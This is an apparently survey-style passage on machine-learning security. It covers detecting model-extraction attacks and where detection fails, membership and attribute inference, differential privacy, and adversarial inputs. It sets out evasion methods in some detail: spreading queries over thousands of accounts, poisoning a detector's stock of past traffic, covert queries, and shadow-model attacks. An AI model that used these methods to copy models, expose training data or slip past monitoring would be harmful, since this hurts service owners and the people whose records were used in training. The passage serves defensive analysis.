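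When $Q$ equals $B$, the distance is zero and the filter flags attackers' pictures exactly as often as honest clients' pictures. If it flags half of all pictures, it correctly passes 50% of the honest ones, as Atli and colleagues say. A company could also set it to flag 1% of each group's pictures, or none.

By the formula, the difference between the two rates can't exceed the distance, so the 98-point difference in the table means that traffic signs and ImageNet pictures hardly overlap. A small difference, like the 19 points for Caltech, is weaker evidence because it could reflect either a real overlap or a poor filter. For Caltech, the filter was at least part of the reason, since the best existing method reached 44 points (88% minus 44%) on the same pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* derives upper limits on detection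 for a related group of defences, which look for similar queries during evasion attacks.

The filters of Kariyappa and Qureshi and of Atli and colleagues both measure how unlike P an input is, but the limit depends only on $Q$ and $B$. The skin company's honest clients send phone pictures, which are unlike P, so an attacker with real clinic photographs would differ from them by sending better pictures. The company could in principle notice this, but a filter that looks for departures from P would accept the clinic photographs. An attacker with skin photographs from the web might be harder to tell from an honest client, even though its data is further from P.

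### Many queries and many accounts

The limit applies to a single query, and a company that can connect an account's queries can do much better. In the skin example, the company could wait for 100 pictures and flag the account if more than 25 show something other than skin. An honest client would send about 10 such pictures and the attacker about 40. In general, if the distance for one query is $t$, and the company knows which set of inputs to count, the chance of missing the attacker and the chance of flagging an honest client after $n$ queries are each at most

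$$e^{-nt^2/2}.$$

For $t=0.3$ and $n=100$, this is about 1.1%. If the distance were 0.05, the company would need 3,600 queries for the same guarantee, and if $Q$ equalled $B$, no number of queries would be enough.

This calculation treats an honest client's pictures as independent draws from $B$, which they rarely are. A man worried about one mole may upload 30 pictures of it, and a tattoo studio may send only pictures of tattoos. Both accounts differ greatly from the average customer's, though neither is hostile. The approaching cars that caused PRADA to make errors are an example from the experiments. A company that monitors accounts therefore has to know how much honest clients differ from each other, as well as what they send on average.

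Spreading queries over many accounts takes away most of the advantage. Over $n$ queries, the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates can't exceed $nt$, where $t$ is the distance for one query. Suppose $t$ is 0.05 and an attacker who wants answers to 50,000 skin photographs sends five from each of 10,000 accounts. The company can then flag the attacker's accounts at most 25 percentage points more often than honest ones, however good its test is. Using this many accounts is plausible, since *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) cites a copying campaign against Anthropic's language model Claude that used about 24,000.

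Splitting queries among several accounts also costs an attacker less than sending the extra queries needed to evade PRADA. The evidence against an account is roughly proportional to $nt^2$. An attacker who sends nine honest-looking pictures for each useful one multiplies $n$ by ten and divides $t$ by ten, so the evidence falls to a tenth but the bill rises tenfold. Dividing the same useful pictures among ten accounts also cuts the evidence against each account to a tenth, without increasing the total number of queries.

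The filter of Atli and colleagues examines each picture separately and keeps no record of the sender, so extra accounts don't weaken it. But it also can't combine evidence across queries, even when one account sends 100,000 of them.

### Queries that look random to an observer

The argument so far puts no limit on the detector's computing power. A real detector has to finish in reasonable time, and cryptographers have shown that this limit can stop it from recognising an attacker even when $Q$ and $B$ are far apart.

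Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, imagine a biologist who wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity, in a laboratory where anybody can watch her experiments. She wants to choose experiments that let her learn a good model without revealing anything to onlookers. A covert learning algorithm guarantees that she ends up with a model about as accurate as the best one of the type she was looking for. It also guarantees that an onlooker who sees every experiment and its result learns no more than he would from some random examples, because he could have used those examples to produce a record that no efficient test could distinguish from the real one.

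One of Canetti and Karchmer's cases is the noisy parity function. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and a secret list specifies some of its positions. The correct answer is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, but the function occasionally gives the wrong answer. Somebody who can choose the inputs can easily find the list by sending strings that contain a single one and repeating each a few times to cancel the errors. An observer would recognise such strings at once. There is thought to be no efficient way to find the list from random strings and their answers alone. Cryptographers call this assumption the hardness of Learning Parity with Noise. Canetti and Karchmer prove that, if it holds, a client can choose queries that reveal the list to her but look uninformative to everyone else.

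Karchmer (2022) applied these ideas to what he calls observational defences, which try to detect copying from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and prevents them from copying the model. If honest clients send random inputs, a complete defence must also let a covert learner through, because no efficient test can tell the learner's queries from theirs. The defence therefore isn't sound.

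This conclusion holds only if the mathematical assumption is true, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also requires honest clients to send the kind of random inputs that the covert learner imitates, and people submitting photographs of moles do not do that. Canetti and Karchmer built algorithms for parity functions and for decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of tests to it, but not for the large neural networks that classify photographs.

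Covert learning is useful only when random examples are not enough to learn the model. They are often enough for image classifiers, as Shafran and colleagues showed with attackers who had a random share of the training pictures. An attacker with such pictures doesn't need to disguise its queries, because they are already ordinary. The cryptographic results mainly give the skin company a reason to distrust anyone who promises a detector that works against every possible attacker.

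### New defences with the old assumption

Some defences still assume that attackers send unfamiliar inputs. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) states that the defender knows attack queries are likely to be out-of-distribution. Its defence protects graph neural networks, whose inputs are networks of connected items, such as the atoms of a molecule. The defence summarises how the items in each input connect, measures how far this summary is from typical ones in the training data, and distorts the model's internal calculations more as the distance grows.

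On a set of molecules, the defence reduced a copy's accuracy from 76.5% to 60.3%. Wen and colleagues also tested attackers with better data, which much earlier work did not. When private data made up 10% of an attacker's queries, the attacker's copy reached 63.6% accuracy, compared with 81.7% when the model was undefended. A copy made by an attacker who generated molecules with realistic structures reached 61.5%.

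Neither test comes close to the case where $Q$ equals $B$. In the first, 90% of the queries were still unfamiliar. In the second, the generated molecules raised the copy's accuracy against an undefended model by only 1.6 points, which suggests that they weren't much closer to the training data than the attacker's usual queries.

Ullah and Khojasteh make the opposite assumption, that the attacker has unlabelled data from P, which, in their words, "disables detection-style defenses by construction". Their defence therefore gives every client the correct top label with distorted class scores, without trying to recognise attackers. Copies trained on those scores lost between 13.3 and 29.6 points of accuracy on three image datasets. The distortion doesn't affect an attacker who trains only on the top label, and the figures suggest that such an attacker does about as well as one with undistorted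 scores. Shafran and colleagues found the same for attackers with in-distribution data. The defence therefore removes information that this attacker hardly needs, and it harms honest clients who rely on the scores.

### What honest clients do to the false-alarm rate

Kariyappa and Qureshi, and Atli and colleagues, used the protected model's test pictures as honest queries, which share their cameras, framing and subjects with the training data. Juuti and colleagues warned that detectors designed to expect honest inputs that resemble the training data may raise many false alarms when honest inputs differ from it.

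How much this matters depends on the service. Photographing a retina takes special equipment, so most retina pictures from honest clients probably resemble the training data, and the 1% false-positive rate in the table may be roughly right. A filter that separates clinic photographs of skin from everyday photographs would receive thousands of phone pictures of skin taken in bathrooms, which have something in common with both. We could learn little from its test results about how many of those pictures it would flag.

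Honest traffic also changes over time. A new phone camera changes the colours in photos, a newspaper article about ticks brings in many photos of bites, or an insurer signs up and sends its whole archive in a week. Each of these changes the filter's false-positive rate, even though the company hasn't altered the filter.

Even an accurate false-positive rate can mislead, because attackers are rare. If $a$ is the share of queries that are hostile, the share of flags that are correct is

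$$\frac{a\cdot\text{TPR}}{a\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

If one query in 1,000 is hostile, a million queries include 1,000 hostile ones. The bird filter, with a true-positive rate of 93% and a false-positive rate of 7%, would flag 930 of them, along with 69,930 of the 999,000 honest queries. Only about 1.3% of its 70,860 flags would be correct. For the traffic-sign filter, with rates of 99% and 1%, the figure would be about 9%. For half of its flags to be correct, the bird filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%.

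When few flags are correct, the consequences depend on what the company does with them. If it pays someone to check each one, that person looks at about 76 flagged pictures to find one hostile query. If it suspends an account after a single flag, it would suspend about 97% of the honest clients who send 50 pictures, assuming a 7% false-positive rate and that the filter's mistakes are independent. If the defence silently returns wrong answers, no one has to review the flags, but 7% of honest clients' queries would get wrong answers.

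### Comparing traffic with past honest traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector for language-model services that compares incoming queries with past honest ones instead of assuming that honest inputs resemble P. The detector needs no examples of attacks. It evaluates 1,500 queries at a time, which may come from one account or many.

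A small language model first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector compares the 1,500 incoming lists with 20 random batches of past honest ones. Its measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)},$$

where $k$ is a score for the similarity of two queries, $x$ and $x'$ are queries from one batch, $y$ and $y'$ are queries from the other, and the bars denote averages over all pairs. If both batches come from the same distribution, queries are as similar across batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues made 1,000 comparisons between honest batches and took the value that 95% of them stayed below.

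In tests on 14 combinations of attack queries and honest queries, the detector flagged 0.3% of the honest batches. It caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the queries were hostile, 93.7% of those with 10% hostile queries and 59.0% of those with 5%. An older method that measures how far queries lie from the centre of the honest ones caught more at 5% (70.5%), but it also flagged 14.2% of honest batches. PRADA transferred badly from pictures to text. In its original form it flagged 51.6% of honest clients and 49.0% of attackers, which is slightly worse than chance.

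These results fit the limits on detection quite closely. A batch with a hostile share $a$ follows the mixture $(1-a)B+aQ$, whose total variation distance from $B$ is $a\cdot\mathrm{TV}(Q,B)$. When 5% of the queries are hostile, this distance is a twentieth of what it would be for an account that sends only the attacker's queries, so the detector needs many queries to detect it. In a separate test on five of the combinations, the detector found 1.2% of the attacks at this level with batches of 100 queries and 74.4% with batches of 1,500.

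At five per cent, a batch of 1,500 queries contains 75 hostile ones. In the example with one hostile query in 1,000, an average batch would contain one or two, and the detector would have almost no chance of detecting them. The detector works when the attacker's queries are concentrated in time or within an account. An attacker who spreads a campaign evenly over a year and 10,000 accounts avoids both kinds of concentration.

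Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who choose queries that resemble honest ones. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, this lowered detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.38% to 67.43%. They tried only this one task and two ways of disguising queries, and they expect stronger attackers to do better.

The detector's main weakness is that it relies on a stock of past queries being honest, and the company can't be sure that they were. Liu and colleagues mixed attack queries into the stock and measured how often the detector flagged batches containing different shares of attack queries.

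| Hostile share of the stock | Honest batches flagged | Batches with 5% hostile flagged | Batches with 10% hostile flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The mixture formula predicts this pattern. If a share $c$ of the stock and a share $a$ of an incoming batch are hostile, the distance between them is $|a-c|\cdot\mathrm{TV}(Q,B)$, which depends on the difference between the two shares and not on how hostile the batch is. The detector flags about 60% of batches when the shares differ by five points, even if the batches are completely honest, and almost none when the shares are equal. If 5% of a company's past traffic was hostile, its detector would therefore raise alarms after the attackers left.

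The 0.3% false-positive rate doesn't account for changes in honest traffic either. For each combination, Liu and colleagues took the honest queries from one source, using 80% as the stock and the rest as the test. They warn that real traffic may drift and make an old stock useless, and they recommend controlled updates, starting from trusted queries. But the recent traffic added in an update may include an attacker's queries. If the attacker starts with a few queries and slowly sends more, the detector could come to treat them as normal.

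## How far do attacks on training-data privacy depend on what the attacker already has?

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a given record was in the training data. A detector that waits for hundreds of suspicious queries does little against this, because the attacker sends only the record itself, perhaps with a few mirrored or shifted versions, and reads the scores. A filter for unfamiliar inputs doesn't help either, because training records are in-distribution. The attacker's harder task is to learn how the model's scores for training records differ from its scores for other records, and most attackers need their own data to do this.

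### Shadow models

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) proposed that the attacker practise on imitations of the company's model, which they called shadow models. The attacker trains these itself, so it knows which data they were trained on.

1. The attacker collects labelled records like the company's and repeatedly splits them at random into a training set and a test set.
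2. It trains one shadow model on each training set, if possible with the same software or cloud service that the company used.
3. It sends both sets to the shadow model and marks each answer "in" or "out".
4. It trains a classifier, the attack model, to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
5. It sends the record it cares about to the real service and gives the answer to the attack model.

The attack works best on models that overfit, meaning they fit the peculiarities of their training records as well as the general pattern. Such a model usually makes more confident predictions on records it was trained on. Shokri and colleagues used Google's Prediction API to train a model on 10,000 shopping histories to sort customers into 100 types. The model overfit severely, with 99.9% accuracy on its training records and 65.6% on others.

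One experiment compared attackers who had real shopping histories with attackers who had to make them up. Half of the candidate records were in the training data, so an attacker who flagged records at random would have been right about half the time.

| Data for the shadow models | Flagged records that were members (precision) | Members that the attack flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real records from the same source | 93.5% | 99.4% |
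| Synthetic records found by querying the model | 89.6% | 52.6% |
| Synthetic records based on population statistics | 79.5% | 99.1% |

For the last row, the attacker knew only how common each purchase was and generated records by drawing each purchase independently. For the middle row, the attacker knew nothing about customers, so it started from random records and changed them until the model classified them confidently. This took an average of 156 queries per record, or about 4.7 million queries for the 30,000 records, which would cost about $7,000 at Google Cloud's image prices. An attacker with real records needs only one query for each candidate. Shokri and colleagues warn that the search may fail on high-resolution images, so it probably wouldn't work against the skin company.

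### Shadow models trained on unrelated data

*ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) showed that the shadow model's data could be much less similar than this. Its attack model uses only the three highest scores, in descending order, and not the classes they belong to, so it can learn from a shadow model built for a completely different task. With a shadow model trained on newsgroup posts, the attack on a CIFAR-100 image classifier had 94% precision and found 93% of the members. With a shadow model trained on pictures from the same dataset, both figures were 95%.

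Unrelated data weakened the attack more in a test on Google's service. Precision against the shopping model fell from 90% to 80% when the shadow model's data came from people's location check-ins instead of shopping histories. The method didn't work for some pairs of datasets, such as handwritten digits and a ten-class version of the shopping data.

Salem and colleagues also tested an attack without a shadow model, in which the attacker flags a record as training data if the model's highest score for it is above a threshold. The attacker sets the threshold by sending random inputs, which are almost certainly not in the training data, and seeing how confident the model is about them. On most datasets, this attack did only slightly worse than their other attacks.

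The CIFAR-100 classifier was an unusually easy target, so the attacks on it are weak evidence that the attacker's data hardly matters. It was only 22% accurate on new pictures, 78 points below its accuracy on its training pictures. With dropout, a standard technique that reduces overfitting by switching off random parts of the network during training, the precision of the attack with same-source data fell from 95% to 61%, while the model's accuracy fell by one point. When a model treats its training records so differently from new ones, almost anyone can identify them, so better-trained models are a more demanding test of how much the attacker's data helps.

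Hiding the model's confidence scores weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. When Shokri and colleagues let a model trained on shopping records return only its top label, the attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%. On a model trained on Texas hospital records, it fell from 83% to 73%. The attack can still use the labels because the model makes different mistakes on records it was trained on than on other records.

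### Comparing each record with itself

A high score can also mean that a record is easy to classify, whether or not the model was trained on it. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) describes an attack that labels a record as training data if the model's error on it is below a fixed threshold, and reports accuracy close to that of Shokri and colleagues' attack. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tests the threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier and finds that it was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest error, which the attack ranks as the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. The attack was good at recognising non-members, but that is of little use to an attacker who wants to identify patients whose records were in the training data.

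Carlini and colleagues proposed the likelihood-ratio attack, which estimates how the model would score each record with and without having trained on it. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record in their training data, and collects their confidence $p$ in the record's correct class. It converts each confidence to log-odds, $\phi=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fits one bell curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models. If the real service's log-odds are $\phi_0$, the attacker calculates

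$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi_0;\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(\phi_0;\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance. A large ratio suggests membership.

Suppose shadow models give a common mole a confidence of 99% whether or not they trained on it, but give an unusual rash 95% if they trained on it and 30% if they didn't. If the skin company's service returns 99% for the mole and 95% for the rash, the rash's score is strong evidence that it was in the training data, while the mole's score is no evidence either way. The threshold attack would rank the mole as more likely to be in the training data because its score is higher.

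Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks should be judged by how many members they find at a very low false-positive rate, because a privacy attack succeeds if it reliably identifies even a few people. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their attack found 8.4% of training-set members for CIFAR-10 and 27.6% for CIFAR-100, while the threshold attack found essentially none.

Their attacker first drew its data from the same collection as the company, so some of its records were in the company's training set. The results didn't change when they instead gave the attacker a separate sample from the same source. In terms of the five levels of data access, the attacker needs the one record it is asking about, but beyond that, other data from P (the training distribution) works as well as training records.

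Data for the same task from another source was less useful. When the company's model was trained on CIFAR-10 and the attacker had ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object, the attack found fewer members at low false-positive rates. Its average performance over all false-positive rates improved, however, and Carlini and colleagues couldn't explain why. Knowing the type of network mattered less. In one test, using the wrong size of network for the shadow models reduced the share of members found from 5% to 4%.

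The attack also exposes some people much more than others. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 out-of-distribution pictures to CIFAR-10's training data and found them easier to detect than ordinary ones. Truex, Liu and colleagues similarly found greater risk for minority groups in unbalanced datasets in *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019). The skin company's patients with rare conditions are therefore probably its most exposed, but an attacker may need real data to find them. Shokri and colleagues tested an attacker who searched for synthetic records. Its precision was below 10% on a few classes that each made up under 0.6% of the training data, because the model had learned too little about those classes to guide the search.

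### One member among a thousand candidates

In all of these tests, half of the candidates were members. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* that members usually make up a much smaller share of a real attacker's candidates. They call this share the prior. For example, if a hospital trains a model on the patients it admitted during an epidemic, the non-members are everyone else in the city.

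The prior matters for the same reason that rare attackers produce mostly false alarms in a detector. Suppose an insurer has a million skin photographs, of which 1,000 were in the skin company's training set, and its attack performs as well as Carlini and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 84 members and 999 non-members, so its precision is

$$\frac{84}{84+999}\approx 7.8\%.$$

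In a test where half the candidates were members, the same attack would have a precision of 98.8%. The insurer can raise its own precision by using a stricter threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the attack on CIFAR-10 found 2.2% of members, which here would mean flagging 22 members and about ten non-members, a precision of 69%.

Jayaraman and colleagues also showed that a lower prior doesn't always protect the company. Their attack combined the model's error on a record with a check of whether small random changes to the record increase that error, which they tend to do when the model has fitted the record closely. On a shopping model that was 100% accurate on its training data and 71% accurate on other data, the attack's best precision was 98.0% with one non-member per member and 97.5% with ten. If the ratio between its two error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to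 about 28% with 999 non-members per member, although an attacker could again choose a stricter threshold.

The prior probability of membership depends on what else the attacker knows. If the insurer can narrow its search to people who attended one of the dozen clinics, and a third of their photographs were in the training set, precision at the 0.1% false-positive rate rises to about 98%. But the insurer then already knows that these people were patients, which is what a positive result would have revealed. The attack would still be harmful if the company had trained a model only on people with melanoma, because membership would reveal the diagnosis.

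### Models that overfit less

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the likelihood-ratio attack on models trained the way a company might train them. They first copied the original set-up, then added stronger measures against overfitting, and then kept those measures but started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. In every case, the attacker had data from P and trained 256 shadow models. The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

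| Training of the company's model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 members found | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93.6% | 10.3% | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 68.2% | 3.1% |
| The same measures and a pretrained network | 97.0% | 0.5% | 83.6% | 2.4% |

Accuracy alone would have been a poor warning of the risk. The original CIFAR-10 model was about six percentage points less accurate on new pictures than on its training pictures, but its average loss, a measure of error that also reflects confidence, was 71 times as high on the new pictures. This ratio was 1.9 with the stronger measures and 1.4 with the pretrained network. Jebreel and Sánchez recommend it as a simple indicator of risk. A company can calculate it without guessing anything about the attacker.

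Jebreel and Sánchez also removed an advantage that earlier tests gave the attacker. Researchers usually set a threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate by looking at the real model's scores for known members and non-members, which an outsider can't do. Jebreel and Sánchez's attacker had to set its threshold using its shadow models. On the CIFAR-10 model with stronger measures, it aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but the real rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between models. Precision was about 91% when a tenth of the candidates were members and 67% when a hundredth were. With the pretrained network, precision was 71% when a tenth were members.

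An attacker in this position can't tell how often it is wrong, even with excellent data. Jebreel and Sánchez think this gives people in the training data some plausible deniability, but they don't claim it removes the risk, since an uncertain match may still be worth investigating. Their tests used everyday pictures, traffic signs and shopping records. If the skin company fine-tuned a public network, its model would probably be closer to the bottom row of the table than the top, but patients with unusual conditions could still be much more exposed than average.

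### Guessing without the model

In attribute inference, an attacker uses a model to work out a missing part of a person's record, such as a diagnosis, from the parts they already have. An attacker who knows the population well can sometimes guess the missing part without the model, so a correct answer can appear to come from the model when it doesn't. Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients over 70 have sun damage. An attacker who guesses that a 75-year-old patient has it will be right nine times in ten. If the attacker consults the model first and is still right nine times in ten, the model has leaked nothing about the patient.

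*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compares attribute inference attacks with imputation on census and Texas hospital data. Imputation means filling in a missing value from its statistical relationship with the other values, and here it was done without the target model. Three of the four black-box attacks tested were less accurate than imputation, and the fourth was about as accurate. This result doesn't cover attackers with white-box access, who may get more from the model's parameters.

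Even if an attacker learns from a model that a visible trait is linked to a disease, the people in the training data may not have lost any privacy by being in it. Shokri and colleagues note that the attacker can use such a link to make guesses about everyone with the trait, including people whose records the company never had. No choice of training records could prevent this without making the model useless. They therefore count as leakage only what a model reveals about its training records beyond what it reveals about anyone else in the population.

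Population knowledge can distort membership tests in a similar way. A fair test draws members and non-members at random from the same source. Researchers who train the model themselves can do this easily, but someone testing a finished language model can't choose what went into it. They might instead use articles from before the end of training as members and later articles as non-members, but this splits the articles by date rather than at random.

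Suppose 30% of the later articles mention a year that none of the earlier ones do. An attacker can call those articles non-members and everything else members. With 1,000 articles of each kind, it gets 300 non-members and all 1,000 members right, for an accuracy of 65%, without sending the model a single query. In general, if the total variation distance between the two sets of articles is $t$, the best attacker who never uses the model has an accuracy of

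$$\frac{1+t}{2}.$$

The accuracy of an attack on the model is evidence of leakage only if it beats this figure, not just 50%. Differences in source, topic or formatting cause the same problem as differences in date. Jebreel and Sánchez cite an earlier warning that test data unlike the training data can make leakage look larger or smaller than it is.

### Language models

Easy text can mislead membership inference attacks even in a fair test. A language model predicts the words of a standard software licence well whether or not that particular copy was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that attacks which ignore the difficulty of each text can't reliably distinguish easy texts outside the training data from hard texts in it.

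The likelihood-ratio attack accounts for difficulty, but the attacker must train many comparison models, which takes a lot of computation for language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran it on models with between 10 million and one billion parameters, training the comparison models on more than 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hayes and colleagues report that attacks that avoid training comparison models are unreliable and that their success is close to arbitrary.

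An attack with low average accuracy can still expose some records. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest, which makes it only 50.05% accurate overall. Still, repeating the test of Hayes and colleagues on a commercial model takes similar text and enough computing power to train many models of comparable size, and few clients have both. Public web text is easy to get, so for large language models the computing power is probably the greater obstacle.

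### A guarantee that holds for every attacker

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(S)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(S')\in O]+\delta.$$

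A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. To see what this does to membership inference, let $S$ contain a patient's photograph and $S'$ lack it, and let $O$ be all the models that would lead the attacker to say "member". The left side is then the attack's true-positive rate and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate, so

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

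The attacker's data, computing power and background knowledge affect which models it puts in $O$. But the definition covers every possible $O$, so the limit holds even for an attacker that has all the other training records, and the company doesn't have to estimate what its clients have.

A service that uses differential privacy still has to choose $\varepsilon$. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a negligible $\delta$, $\varepsilon=1$ limits the attacker to finding at most 0.27% of the training set's members. With $\varepsilon=5$ the limit is 14.8%, which is above the 8.4% that Carlini and colleagues achieved on an unprotected model. Jayaraman and colleagues' attacks succeeded against differentially private models only when $\varepsilon$ was far too large to guarantee much privacy in theory.

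Companies usually get the guarantee by limiting how much each record can change the model at each training step and adding random noise. Jebreel and Sánchez regard $\varepsilon\le 1$ as meaningful protection, but say the method takes much more computation and inevitably makes models less useful. Jayaraman and colleagues say that a useful model is rarely possible with an $\varepsilon$ small enough for a strong guarantee. The skin company would probably notice the loss most on rare conditions, since noise that hides one patient's photograph can also hide a pattern that appears in only thirty photographs. Jebreel and Sánchez consider ordinary measures against overfitting a better compromise, but those come with no guarantee, so the company would again have to test against the attackers it can think of.

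Differential privacy doesn't stop a competitor from copying the model or a clinic employee from leaking a folder. It also doesn't hide facts about the population, such as the link between age and sun damage, which the model would have learned without any one patient's data. The definition protects one record at a time. If a patient has $k$ photographs in the training set and $\delta$ is zero, applying the inequality $k$ times replaces $e^{\varepsilon}$ with $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and three photographs, the factor rises from 2.7 to about 20. The skin company would therefore have to treat all of a patient's photographs as a single record to give each patient the protection it advertises.

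## Which inputs can a client control, and what follows for manipulated inputs?

The more of an input an attacker can change, the easier it is to make the model give a wrong answer. Services differ a lot in how much of the input they let clients control.

1. The raw input, such as a photograph of skin.
2. Features that the client's own device computes. The company's phone app might measure a mole's width, colour and asymmetry and send only those numbers.
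3. Some fields of a record. An insurer's fraud model might combine the claim that a clinic submits with the insurer's own records of the clinic's past claims. The clinic writes the first part but can only slowly influence the second.
4. Data that later enters training. If the company retrains its model on uploaded photographs, a client can affect the answers that other people get.

In the second case, clients make what Tramèr and colleagues call direct queries. The skin company might choose this design for privacy, since the photograph would never leave the phone. But a client could then send combinations of numbers that no photograph would produce, which it couldn't do if the company did the measuring. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many services accepted records with some fields left empty, which made some of their copying attacks far more effective.

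### Grading what an attacker knows and can change

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, grade attackers on four scales, whose initials spell FAIL.

- Features: which of the model's input features the attacker knows.
- Algorithm: how much it knows about the learning method and the model's parameters.
- Instances: which labelled training records it has.
- Leverage: which features it can change.

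The five levels of data access correspond roughly to the third scale. The fourth scale is separate because an attacker may know about a feature but be unable to change it. For example, one system that Suciu and colleagues studied predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. An attacker could look up most of its 72 features because they come from Twitter and public vulnerability databases. The attacker can post tweets, but can't edit the severity scores in the databases or stop other people from tweeting.

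Suciu and colleagues measured the effect of leverage by attacking a classifier of handwritten digits while limiting the changes to the middle of each picture. The attack worked much less often when the attacker could change only a small part, but an attacker who could change 62% of the picture did about as well as one who could change all of it. Protecting a few fields of a record may therefore do little to stop an attacker who controls the rest.

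### Changes that a real payment or file can't have

Suppose a bank's fraud model gives each payment the score

$$s = 0.004A - 0.01D + 0.3N,$$

where $A$ is the amount in dollars, $D$ is the age of the account in days and $N$ is the number of payments the account has made that day. The bank blocks payments that score above 2. A thief with a two-day-old account who tries to move $900 gets a score of 3.88. On paper, the thief can fix this by changing $D$ to 400, which lowers the score to −0.1. In reality, the bank takes $D$ from its own records, and the thief would have to wait over a year.

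The thief could also send nine payments of $100. The first would score only 0.68, but each payment raises $N$, and the bank would block the sixth, which scores 2.18. The thief would get $500 instead of $900.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a general account of such obstacles. They call the model's numbers the feature space, and the real payments, files or photographs the problem space. A real attack has to satisfy four constraints. The attacker must have some way of making the change, the changed object must still do its job, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive automatic processing, such as software that removes unused code. Meeting these constraints usually alters other features as well. If $x$ is the original list of features and $\delta$ the change that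 the attacker wants, the real object ends up with the features

$$x+\delta+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side effects. In the bank example, $\delta$ is the smaller amount and $\eta$ is the growing number of payments.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack exists in feature space under the same constraints. The reverse holds if the attacker can also make real changes that produce any permitted feature values. Photographs come close to meeting this condition, because an attacker can alter each pixel independently. Success against an image classifier is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on payments or files.

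These constraints don't always stop attackers. Suciu and colleagues planned 25,482 altered Android apps and failed to build valid files for 5,850 of them, or 23%. They attribute the failures to mismatches between the model's feature names and the apps' configuration files, which a better tool might have handled. Pierazzi and colleagues automatically altered malicious apps so that they still worked but evaded both the malware detector DREBIN and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. Their attacker knew everything about the detector, so an ordinary client would probably find this harder. The bank's record of the account's age is a firmer obstacle than the rules of a file format, because the thief can't write software that changes it.

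### Attacks made on another model

A client who can't read the service's parameters can still alter a picture to fool a surrogate model, then send that picture to the service. If it also fools the service's model, the attack has transferred. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make related mistakes. The attacker may need to send only one query, so a query limit or a price per image does little to stop the attack.

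Attacks developed on a surrogate can fail against the real model if the surrogate was trained on the wrong data. In Suciu and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 80% of the time when the attacker knew the model completely, but only 19% when the attacker had to train a surrogate on part of the model's training data. An earlier study had reported over 80% with a surrogate. Suciu and colleagues attributed the difference to how that study built its surrogate's training set, which made the surrogate a closer copy of the real model. They also tested attackers who saw only the middle of each picture, and these attackers usually fooled their own surrogate but rarely the real model. An attacker who tests only on a surrogate may therefore badly overestimate the chance of success.

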